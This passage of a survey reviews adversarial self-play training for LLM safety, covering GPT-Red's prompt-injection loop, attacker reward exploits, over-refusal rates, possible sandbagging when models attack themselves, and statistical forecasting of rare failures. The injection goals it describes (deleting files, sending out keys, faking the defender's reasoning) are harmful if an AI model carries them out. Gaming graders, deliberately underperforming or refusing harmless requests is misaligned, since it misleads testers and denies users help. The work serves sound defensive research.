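However, the conversation examples reduced the advantage for all four models that still had their refusal training. Self-play without them made Qwen2.5-7B worse at answering ordinary instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to such instructions with those of a stronger model, fell from 35.0% to 14.9%. Adding the examples brought the win rate back to 35.8%, but harmful replies in the table rose from 7.7% to 17.2%, more than the 13.6% for the same model trained on fixed attacks without the examples.

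The advantage was also less consistent on other tests. DAN is a collection of well-known jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. With the conversation examples included, self-play did better on DAN than fixed attacks for three of the five models and slightly worse for the other two.

Some of the added safety came from refusing more. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. After self-play it answered 83.2%, or 90.8% with the conversation examples. A version of self-play without private reasoning answered only 45.2%, though it had the lowest rate of harmful replies on several benchmarks. The harmless seeds evidently didn't remove the incentive to over-refuse, at least for this model.

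In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues report that self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had safety training. A relative reduction can make a method look more effective than it is when the starting rate is low. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 5.6% to 0.3%, a 95% reduction. On a harder benchmark, it fell from 74.2% to 24.7%, which is a 67% reduction but removed far more failures.

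All the training games consisted of a single request and reply, but some of the protection carried over to attacks spread over three turns. Liu and colleagues tested this with 50 harmful goals and ten attack plans for each. The attack success rate fell from 76% to 42% against Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 88% to 80% against Qwen2.5-7B. A model can therefore improve a great deal on single requests and still fail most of the time when the attacker has several turns.

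### Replaying old failures and training the judge

A model trained only against its latest opponent may forget how to handle earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Self-Play, which also uses one model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful goal). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1.

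What Safety Self-Play adds is a store of failures. If the attacker does badly on a goal, the program saves the goal, and if the defender does badly against an attack, it saves the attack. It later brings these cases back into training in order of a priority score:

priority = (1 − r̄) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the reward the model earned the last time it faced the case, n is how many times the program has replayed the case, N is the number of cases in the store, and c is a constant. The first part of the formula favours cases the model still gets wrong, and the second favours cases the program has rarely replayed. Once the reward passes a threshold, the program deletes the case.

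Wang and colleagues tested the resulting model with PAIR, an attack in which a separate language model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's answers. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. It was 12.1% when the same model was trained with MART, an earlier method in which a separate attacker and target improve over several rounds. But all 5,000 training goals were harmful and a refusal earned the defender the full reward, so the game, unlike Self-RedTeam, gave the model no incentive to answer harmless requests.

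Both methods keep the judge fixed. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains it along with the attacker and defender. It uses three separate models and updates the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. The attacker earns reward for attacks that work on several different models, and loses some if an attack resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning. The judge learns from the attacks and replies that the other two produce. A group of other models labels these by majority vote, so the standard for what counts as harmful still comes from outside the three models being trained.

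Tan and colleagues also change the defender's reward. An unsafe reply scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and a reply that is both safe and helpful scores +1. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, rewards the defender more for refusing a harmful request than for answering it with safe advice. After ten rounds of training with Tan and colleagues' method, the success rate of attacks from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on Qwen3-14B. The model's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and instruction-following hardly changed.

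Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also drop the zero-sum rule. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, they train two separate models together in a game where one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

All of these experiments used small models and mostly short exchanges. GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, applies joint training to frontier models and to agents that use tools. It mainly targets prompt injections, though it also trained on jailbreaks.

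OpenAI built the training environments by converting tasks it already used to teach its models useful skills. While the defender is searching the web, reading email, calling a developer's software or editing code, the program pauses it and lets the attacker alter part of what it is about to read. In some environments, the attacker has to hide its instructions in an image, such as a banner or a scanned document. Others test whether a user's message can override a developer's rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. OpenAI can convert new tasks in the same way, so the attacks can cover new kinds of work as its models learn to do them.

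Wallace and colleagues describe a loop with seven steps:

1. The program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to delete files or send a password-like key to an outside address. It also tells the attacker what a realistic adversary might know, for instance the user's last message.
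3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender resumes its task from there.
6. The program works out the rewards. The attacker earns its reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns its own for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
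7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards in step 6 are usually not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the attack but fails its task, neither side gets a reward, so the theorem about Nash equilibria doesn't directly apply. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task serves the same purpose as the harmless seeds in Self-RedTeam, because a model that stops at the first sign of an attack gets little reward.

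OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker, which started as GPT-5.5, would keep its other abilities, such as following instructions and using coding tools.

### Keeping the attacks valid

Rewarding an attacker for success encourages it to cheat, for instance by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach. OpenAI lets the attacker alter only one tool result or a few unimportant files. The program may also require an attack to match the format of the result it replaces or stay within a certain length. Some checks are ordinary code, while others use language models.

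Jailbreaks need different rules. The program rejects a request that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation or some other superficial change, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. A grader scores the rest by how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, so an attacker gets some credit even when the defender helps only partly.

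Wallace and colleagues examined these checks by hand and judged them highly effective, but their examples show that some exploits got through in related experiments. In one environment, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted that reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks among their attackers. A defender penalised for answering in Chinese learns nothing about resisting manipulation and may learn to refuse reasonable requests.

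### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments, OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender that was also learning, but the attacker still often collapsed into a narrow class of attacks. This weakens the simplest version of the argument for joint training, which is that a changing defender is enough to keep the attacks varied.

OpenAI's solution was to train against many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its weaknesses. The test described earlier, in which attacks found against one model often failed on eight others, supports this explanation. But all nine defenders in that test were frozen, so the attacks varied because the opponents were different, even though none of them was learning.

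The evidence for using opponents that learn comes from smaller, controlled experiments. The attacker was an internal helpful-only model, and the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker put prompt injections in lower-priority messages, and the defender tried to resist them. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and the cycle repeated. Simple attempts to cancel the earlier instructions appeared early in training, while more elaborate attacks, such as text made to look like the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

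Such a cycle could also mean that each model was forgetting what it had learned before, so that neither improved overall. To check, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models during training and tested the attackers against defenders from other stages. Later attackers did better against almost every saved defender, including the early ones, while early attackers did poorly. An attacker that had only adapted to its latest opponent would have lost some of its ability to beat older ones. This is good evidence that the attacker really improved, although it comes from one type of task and not from the training of GPT-Red itself.

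The defenders' robustness to attacks they had not trained on also rose fairly steadily during self-play. Defenders that faced a frozen attacker improved more slowly and finished less robust, even when that attacker could try out its attacks before submitting them.

However, the frozen attackers in this comparison were ordinary models given a prompt, with no training as attackers. The result shows that a defender benefits more from training against a trained attacker than against an untrained one. Isolating the benefit of training both models at the same time would have required a comparison with an attacker that was trained to a high standard and then frozen. Self-RedTeam has a similar gap, because its fixed attacks came from an existing dataset rather than from a strong attacker trained in advance.

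According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red's own training had finished. GPT-5.6, the production model, therefore learned from an attacker that did not keep adapting to it. OpenAI used self-play to produce a strong attacker, so any gain in GPT-5.6's robustness is only indirect evidence for training attacker and defender together.

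### OpenAI's "flywheel"

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expect each more robust GPT model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker to help make later models more robust. They call this a self-improvement flywheel. In its announcement, OpenAI compares the process to the way AI agents already help develop more capable models.

OpenAI has completed part of this cycle more than once. Before GPT-Red, it trained a series of weaker attackers and used their attacks on successive production models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. When researchers replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on models up to GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier models as on later ones. This is consistent with a steady gain in robustness, but the models also differed in many other ways.

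There is less evidence for the other half of the cycle, in which a more robust model leads to a stronger attacker. Each attacker in OpenAI's series was stronger than the one before, but OpenAI also gave each one more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from facing tougher defenders. In the controlled experiments, attackers did improve as their opponents improved, but only within single training runs on one kind of task.

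A very robust defender could slow joint training, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little guidance about what to try next. Partial credit for partly harmful answers helps with jailbreaks, but not with a prompt injection that has to delete a file or send a key, which either works or doesn't. Including older, weaker defenders would give the attacker more successes, but it might learn attacks that no longer work on the newest model.

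## The case for keeping attacker and target apart

When attacker and defender share weights, training one role also changes the other. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the two roles then gradually come to agree, and the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* supports a different objection. When a model that has just resisted an attack has to write a better one in the same conversation, it often refuses or writes a weak one.

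These objections call for different solutions. If shared weights are the problem, the developer has to train two models, or at least two sets of weights. The developer can fix the problem of a shared conversation by opening a new one, and can still use a copy of the target as the attacker.

### An equilibrium that is safe but useless

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam guarantees that a defender at a Nash equilibrium never gives an unsafe reply. La Malfa and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that very different defenders satisfy it.

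They keep the theorem's scoring but set a refusal at exactly 0. Some requests are malicious, meaning that no safe reply to them can score above 0. At least two kinds of equilibrium are then possible:

- **The defender refuses everything.** This is the useless equilibrium described earlier, in which the attacker sends only malicious requests.
- **The defender is ideal.** It stays safe on malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. The attacker does best by sending only malicious requests, since any other request would earn the defender a positive score.

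La Malfa and colleagues describe these as the equilibria with the lowest and highest payoffs for the defender, but all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same payoff, which here is 0. The two defenders differ only on harmless requests, which the attacker has no reason to send, so training on the game's score doesn't favor the useful one.

The first equilibrium depends on the attacker making only malicious requests. La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers close to a reference attacker that does this. They prove that if the total variation distance between two attackers is D, a defender's average scores against them differ by at most 2D. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two attackers' probabilities of making a request from any given set.) A small change in the attacker can therefore raise the defender's average score for answering only slightly.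 But the defender would have a reason to stop refusing if answering scored even slightly higher than refusing, so they also have to assume that it never does.

Self-RedTeam's actual training game does not meet that condition. Half of its seeds are harmless, and in the 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues had the attacker rewrite only half of all seeds and sent the rest to the defender unchanged. So about a quarter of the requests the defender received were harmless ones that the attacker could not change. The defender lost points for refusing them, so a defender that refused everything could always score higher by answering them.

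This penalty limited over-refusal but did not eliminate it. After self-play, Qwen2.5-7B answered 95.2% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99.2%. The objection is more serious for methods such as Safety Self-Play, which trains only on harmful goals and gives full reward for refusing.

### What shared weights do to an update

The second part of La Malfa and colleagues' argument concerns the training itself. Let π(x) be the probability that the model, as attacker, writes the attack x, and π(y | x) the probability that the same model, as defender, replies with y. The defender's score is s(x, y) and the attacker's is −s(x, y). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. La Malfa and colleagues give the joint update for both roles as

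E[ s(x, y) · ( ∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(x) ) ]

The first gradient changes how the model replies, and the second changes which attacks it writes. What they do depends on whether the attack worked:

- **The attack fails and s is positive.** The update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model learns to avoid attacks it can already handle, which makes its two roles consistent with each other without leading it to stronger attacks.
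- **The attack succeeds and s is negative.** The update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Both changes act on the same weights at once, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that they collide, leaving both roles mediocre.

A separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail, so the argument about failed attacks is weaker than it seems. Only the collision depends on the attacker and target sharing weights.

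The formula above also does not follow from La Malfa and colleagues' definitions. They define the defender's objective as the average of s(x, y) and the attacker's as the average of −s(x, y), with the same weights producing both x and y. The gradients of these two objectives always add up to zero, so the joint update would do nothing. To get the formula, each role's gradient has to pass only through the text that role wrote. Self-RedTeam does work this way, so the formula is a fair description of its training.

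The same problem affects their calculation of how a small step that improves the defender changes the attacker's objective. If the step has size η, J_D is the defender's objective and J_A the attacker's, the change is approximately

η ⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that when it is positive, improving one role can also improve the other. But if J_A is the negative of J_D, the inner product can never be positive.

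The argument can be repaired. Let g_D and g_A be the gradients for the two roles when each passes only through its own text. After a joint step, the defender's average score against the old attacker rises by about

η ( ‖g_D‖² + ⟨g_D, g_A⟩ )

and the attacker's average score against the old defender rises by about

η ( ‖g_A‖² + ⟨g_D, g_A⟩ )

With separate weights, the term ⟨g_D, g_A⟩ disappears. Sharing weights slows learning in both roles if this term is negative, helps both if it is positive, and matters little if it is close to zero. The algebra alone does not determine which case applies. Knowing what makes a request harmful is useful in both roles, which could make the term positive. But learning to refuse as a defender could make the model more likely to refuse when acting as the attacker, which could make the term negative. Measuring the term during training would help to answer this,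 but La Malfa and colleagues compare trained models instead.

### Signs of drift in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues standardise the rewards for each role separately, which addresses part of the problem. If the defender wins 95 games out of 100, the attacker scores −1 in 95 games and +1 in five, and without standardisation most of its update would consist of making failed attacks less likely. After standardisation, a failure counts as about −0.2 and a success as about +4.4, so each success affects the update much more than each failure. Subtracting the average also removes a lot of noise from each batch without changing the direction of the update over many games. Standardisation does not stop one role's update from affecting the other.

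The greater variety of attacks in self-play, described earlier, is also evidence against the attacker and defender drifting into agreement. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker with its own weights against a learning defender, so their experiments can't show what is lost by sharing weights. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, which suggests that a changing opponent is not enough to keep attacks varied.

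The most direct sign of drift comes from the same paper. In one of eight training runs, the model started refusing to write attacks after about 200 steps, though less than 10% of the time. In one case it refused even to rewrite a harmless question about the Khmer Rouge. The attacker gets no reward for refusing in this game, so the model probably learned to refuse from playing the defender.

Liu and colleagues present this as a safety feature that emerged from sharing weights. But the model from this run was no safer as a defender than the others. It gave harmful replies to 26.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, compared with an average of 24.0% across the eight runs.

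### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which keeps the attacker's and defender's updates separate without training two full models. It freezes the base model and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. The attacker can then influence the defender only through the attacks it sends. The method uses the same seeds, judge and game as Self-RedTeam.

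The table compares the two methods on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The four safety columns show the share of attempts in which an adversarial prompt drew a harmful reply, so lower is better. The last column shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, mathematics and reading comprehension.

| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 28.2% | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% | 74.5% |
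| 3B, Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| 3B, separate adapters | 12.2% | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% | 73.8% |
| 7B, before training | 27.9% | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% | 85.0% |
| 7B, Self-RedTeam | 17.8% | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% | 81.8% |
| 7B, separate adapters | 16.9% | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 84.7% |
| 14B, before training | 14.6% | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% | 87.4% |
| 14B, Self-RedTeam | 11.6% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% | 87.8% |
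| 14B, separate adapters | 13.1% | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% | 87.4% |

Separate adapters are clearly better than Self-RedTeam's shared weights at 3 billion parameters, about equal at 7 billion, and worse on three of the four safety tests at 14 billion. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart even when they share weights. Another explanation is that Self-RedTeam changes all the weights, which seems to have damaged the smallest model's reasoning, while adapter training adjusts far fewer. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it changes both weight sharing and the number of weights trained. Training a single adapter for both roles would have separated the two effects.

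The result also depends on which version of Self-RedTeam is the baseline. La Malfa and colleagues measured 17.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model on WildGuardTest, which is close to Liu and colleagues' own figure with conversation examples but more than twice their figure without them. The adapters would narrowly beat the version with conversation examples and clearly lose to the one without, although the two papers may have run the benchmark differently.

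Training the adapters was sometimes unstable. With larger adapters, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed between steps 50 and 100. It then answered only 3.2% of harmless requests acceptably, while the measured attack success rate was 100% on WildJailbreak and DAN. Collapsed models typically produced strings of exclamation marks, so the automated scoring may have counted nonsense as successful attacks.

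There is better evidence that separation produces stronger attackers. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and sent the results to the original, untrained Qwen model of the same size. GPT-5.4 judged whether the replies gave substantive harmful help. The adapter-trained attackers succeeded on 35% of requests at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. When each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, the adapter-trained attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion, compared with 6% at both sizes for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

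According to GPT-5.4's analysis, which La Malfa and colleagues print in full, the smallest Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack, which explains part of the difference at that size. The 7-billion-parameter attacker did write coherent attacks, but they were often too short or too thinly disguised. The adapter-trained attacker's prompts at 7 billion parameters were nearly three times as long on average and placed the request in a more detailed scenario. The two methods' attacks were about equally varied in meaning.

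### Separate models with different goals

Paulus and colleagues go further and train two complete models in a game they call AdvGame. One of their reasons, they argue, is that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is itself unsafe to deploy as a defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it minimal, because their defender resists most attacks and a developer can keep the attacker's instructions private. Keeping them private would not protect a model with public weights if someone else worked out similar instructions.

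Using separate models also lets the attacker and defender start from different versions, which shared weights don't allow. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version without its refusal behaviour as the attacker and kept the ordinary one as the defender. A developer can also train one separate attacker against many defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

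AdvGame's other major change is that the game is not zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained. They therefore give the attacker a goal of its own:

| Seed request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
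|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe reply on a related subject | A reply that complies |
| Harmless | A reply that complies | A reply that avoids the request |

Gibberish now earns neither side anything. The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

Paulus and colleagues also replace numerical scores with comparisons, because they consider a language model more reliable at choosing the better of two replies than at grading one. A round goes as follows:

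1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request.
2. The judge checks that each version keeps the seed's meaning. If only one does, that version wins automatically.
3. The defender writes two replies to each valid version.
4. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, according to the defender's goal.
5. If both versions are valid, the judge compares them by looking at the defender's better reply to each, and picks the one that came closer to the attacker's goal. This makes the attacker practise against the defender at its best.
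6. Training makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

For the defender, step 6 reduces the loss

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] )

Here y₊ is the winning reply, y₋ the losing one, and π₀ the starting model. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winning reply becomes more probable relative to the losing one than it was under π₀. The parameter β controls how far the model can move from π₀. The attacker's loss has the same form, with attacks in place of replies.

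Paulus and colleagues also show that, with both models kept near their starting points, their game would have exactly one equilibrium if each player could choose any probability distribution over texts. An attacker held near its starting model never completely stops sending any kind of request that model would send, so the defender's behaviour on harmless requests always matters. However, the equilibrium no longer guarantees a safe reply to every input, because the defender is also held near a starting model that sometimes replies unsafely.

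The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every row except the last gives attack success rates. The first four tests count each fixed prompt once. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model, so their figures are the share of harmful goals achieved.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, before | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
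|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

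AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on most tests. The main exceptions were GCG, which uses the target's gradients to build unreadable strings, and DAN on Llama. AdvGame trains only against attacks in readable language, so its weaker result on GCG is not surprising. Llama also kept its general abilities better under AdvGame. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 29.9% to 32.8%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 13.1%. But AdvGame did not solve over-refusal, since Llama answered slightly fewer of the harmless requests than after Self-RedTeam.

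AdvGame changes several things at once, so separate weights may not be the cause of these gains. Paulus and colleagues tested variants of it on Qwen2.5-7B, and the results give some idea of which changes matter. In the table, "weight averaging" means generating the training texts with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
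|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores and standard reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full AdvGame, but judging each reply on its own | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full AdvGame, but without weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Full AdvGame, but with an attacker trained only on format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

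The method in the second row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its rewards and its use of separate models. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two tests. Without weight averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, even though its models were separate. Separation may help, but how the judge compares replies and how stable training is seem to matter at least as much.

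In the last row, the attacker learned only to write in the right format, not to attack better, yet the defender got most of the benefit of joint training. But training the attacker to attack better roughly halved the failures on WildJailbreak.

### A good critic but a poor attacker

In all of these training methods, the defender sees only the finished attack. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* studies a closer form of self-attack, in which the target resists an attack and then helps to improve attacks on itself in the same conversation, and no weights change.

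The targets were agents doing simulated work in telecoms, office workflows, customer management and coding. Some attacks were direct harmful requests, and others were prompt injections. A program checked whether each attack had achieved its harmful goal in the simulated environment. After a failed attempt, a critic explained what had gone wrong and a proposer wrote the next attack. The researchers compared three ways of assigning these jobs, always using the same underlying model for the target, critic and proposer. The figures are the share of tasks in which the attack eventually succeeded.

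| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | All tasks | Direct requests | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| The target's own session | A separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| The target's own session | The target's own session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic because its session still contained its instructions, the results of its tool calls and, in some systems, its own reasoning, while a separate critic had only the record that the testing program passed on. Removing the reasoning from the target's session lowered success by 6 to 17 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 42% to 25% on direct requests and from 31% to 17% on prompt injections.

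The separate critic ran on the same model as the target and still did worse, so the target's advantage came from information in the conversation rather than from its weights. This weakens the version of the argument for self-attack that relies on the model's weights.

When the target's session took over writing the next attack, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. The effect varied greatly between systems. GPT-5.1 running in OpenClaw, a framework for agents, went from almost no refusals to refusing in 84.0% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 71% to 80% of tasks under all three arrangements, and its success rate fell much less.

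A model can also do worse at attacking itself when it rarely refuses. GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it had to write attacks on itself, but its success rate still fell from 85.5% to 60.6% on direct requests and by 22 points on prompt injections. The researchers call this consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but they do not claim to know the model's motive. A simpler possible explanation is that the separate attacker may have had better information and clearer instructions, because it kept a history of earlier attempts and worked in a session set up for attacking.

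The weakness may also be specific to certain models. On a smaller set of tasks with GPT-5.5, letting the target write its own attacks reduced success by only 2.4 to 3.7 points on direct requests and 6.6 to 10.6 points on prompt injections. In three of the four GPT-5.5 comparisons, the target working alone did better than a separate critic and attacker. The paper does not give the number of attempts allowed per task or the uncertainty of its estimates, so small differences may be due to chance.

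A model that refuses to attack itself, or does so only weakly, will find few failures. The immediate danger is that a tester will take this as evidence that the target is robust. In this experiment, giving the target's diagnosis to the same model in a new session raised the overall success rate from 46.2% to 63.2%.

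## How many prompts it takes to find a failure

Even a weak attacker can find failures if it writes enough prompts. Suppose each prompt independently has the same probability p of making the target fail. The attacker then needs 1/p prompts per failure on average, and the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

DeepMind's untrained Gopher attacker achieved a failure rate of 3.7%. At that rate, it takes an average of about 27 prompts to find a failure, 19 prompts for an even chance of finding at least one, and 80 for a 95% chance.

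| Failure rate per prompt | Prompts per failure, on average | Prompts for an even chance of one | Prompts for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.3% (Gopher after reinforcement learning, weak penalty) | 2.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3.7% (Gopher with a one-line prompt) | 27 | 19 | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 1 million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

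Training the attacker saves about 25 prompts per failure against a target as easy to break as the Gopher chatbot. That is hardly worth the effort if the tester only wants to know whether failures exist. The saving grows as targets become harder to break. Prompt injections against Anthropic's Opus 5 have a reported single-attempt success rate of 0.2%, so a tester would need about 500 attempts per success, even with strong attacks.

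### When no test fails

A clean result still leaves room for failures, and the same formula shows how much. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

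After 500,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is six failures per million, so a billion similar uses could still produce about 6,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

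The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the 500,000 prompts are really 1,000 templates with small changes, and all versions of a template pass or fail together, the effective number of tests is 1,000 and the bound rises to 0.3%. The bound also assumes that the deployed system is the one the developer tested and that the judge detects every failure. A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the bound.

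The most important assumption is that the test prompts resemble the ones users send, and an attacker's prompts don't. An attacker writes far more hostile prompts than ordinary users do, so the failure rate in testing may greatly overstate the rate in normal use. But the attacker may never write some kinds of request that users do send. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that always makes the model fail, and the attacker never writes one like it. All 500,000 tests could pass, yet a billion real uses would produce about 100,000 failures.

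Importance sampling can correct for part of this mismatch. As *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes it, the tester deliberately oversamples inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweights the results to estimate the risk under the original distribution. Each failure counts in proportion to

(probability of the prompt in real use) / (probability that the attacker writes it)

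The numerator of this fraction is hard to estimate for free-form text. The correction also doesn't account for prompts that the attacker never writes.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether each test passed throws away information. A prompt that the target refuses once may still succeed one time in a thousand. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use the highest values in a small test set to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. Their main method works as follows:

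1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.
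5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest values behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is almost straight on this scale. Two other types of tail are possible, but Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting the Gumbel type and then test whether the forecasts work.

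In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant factor, where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase gives forecasts of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

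The forecast tail also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one of many prompts produces a failure can be high even when the probability for each prompt is low. Jones and colleagues found cases in which no single prompt reliably produced harmful information, but a large number of prompts together probably would.

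### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The targets included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the tests came close to a model attacking itself. The researchers discarded prompts that contained a key word from the answer. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

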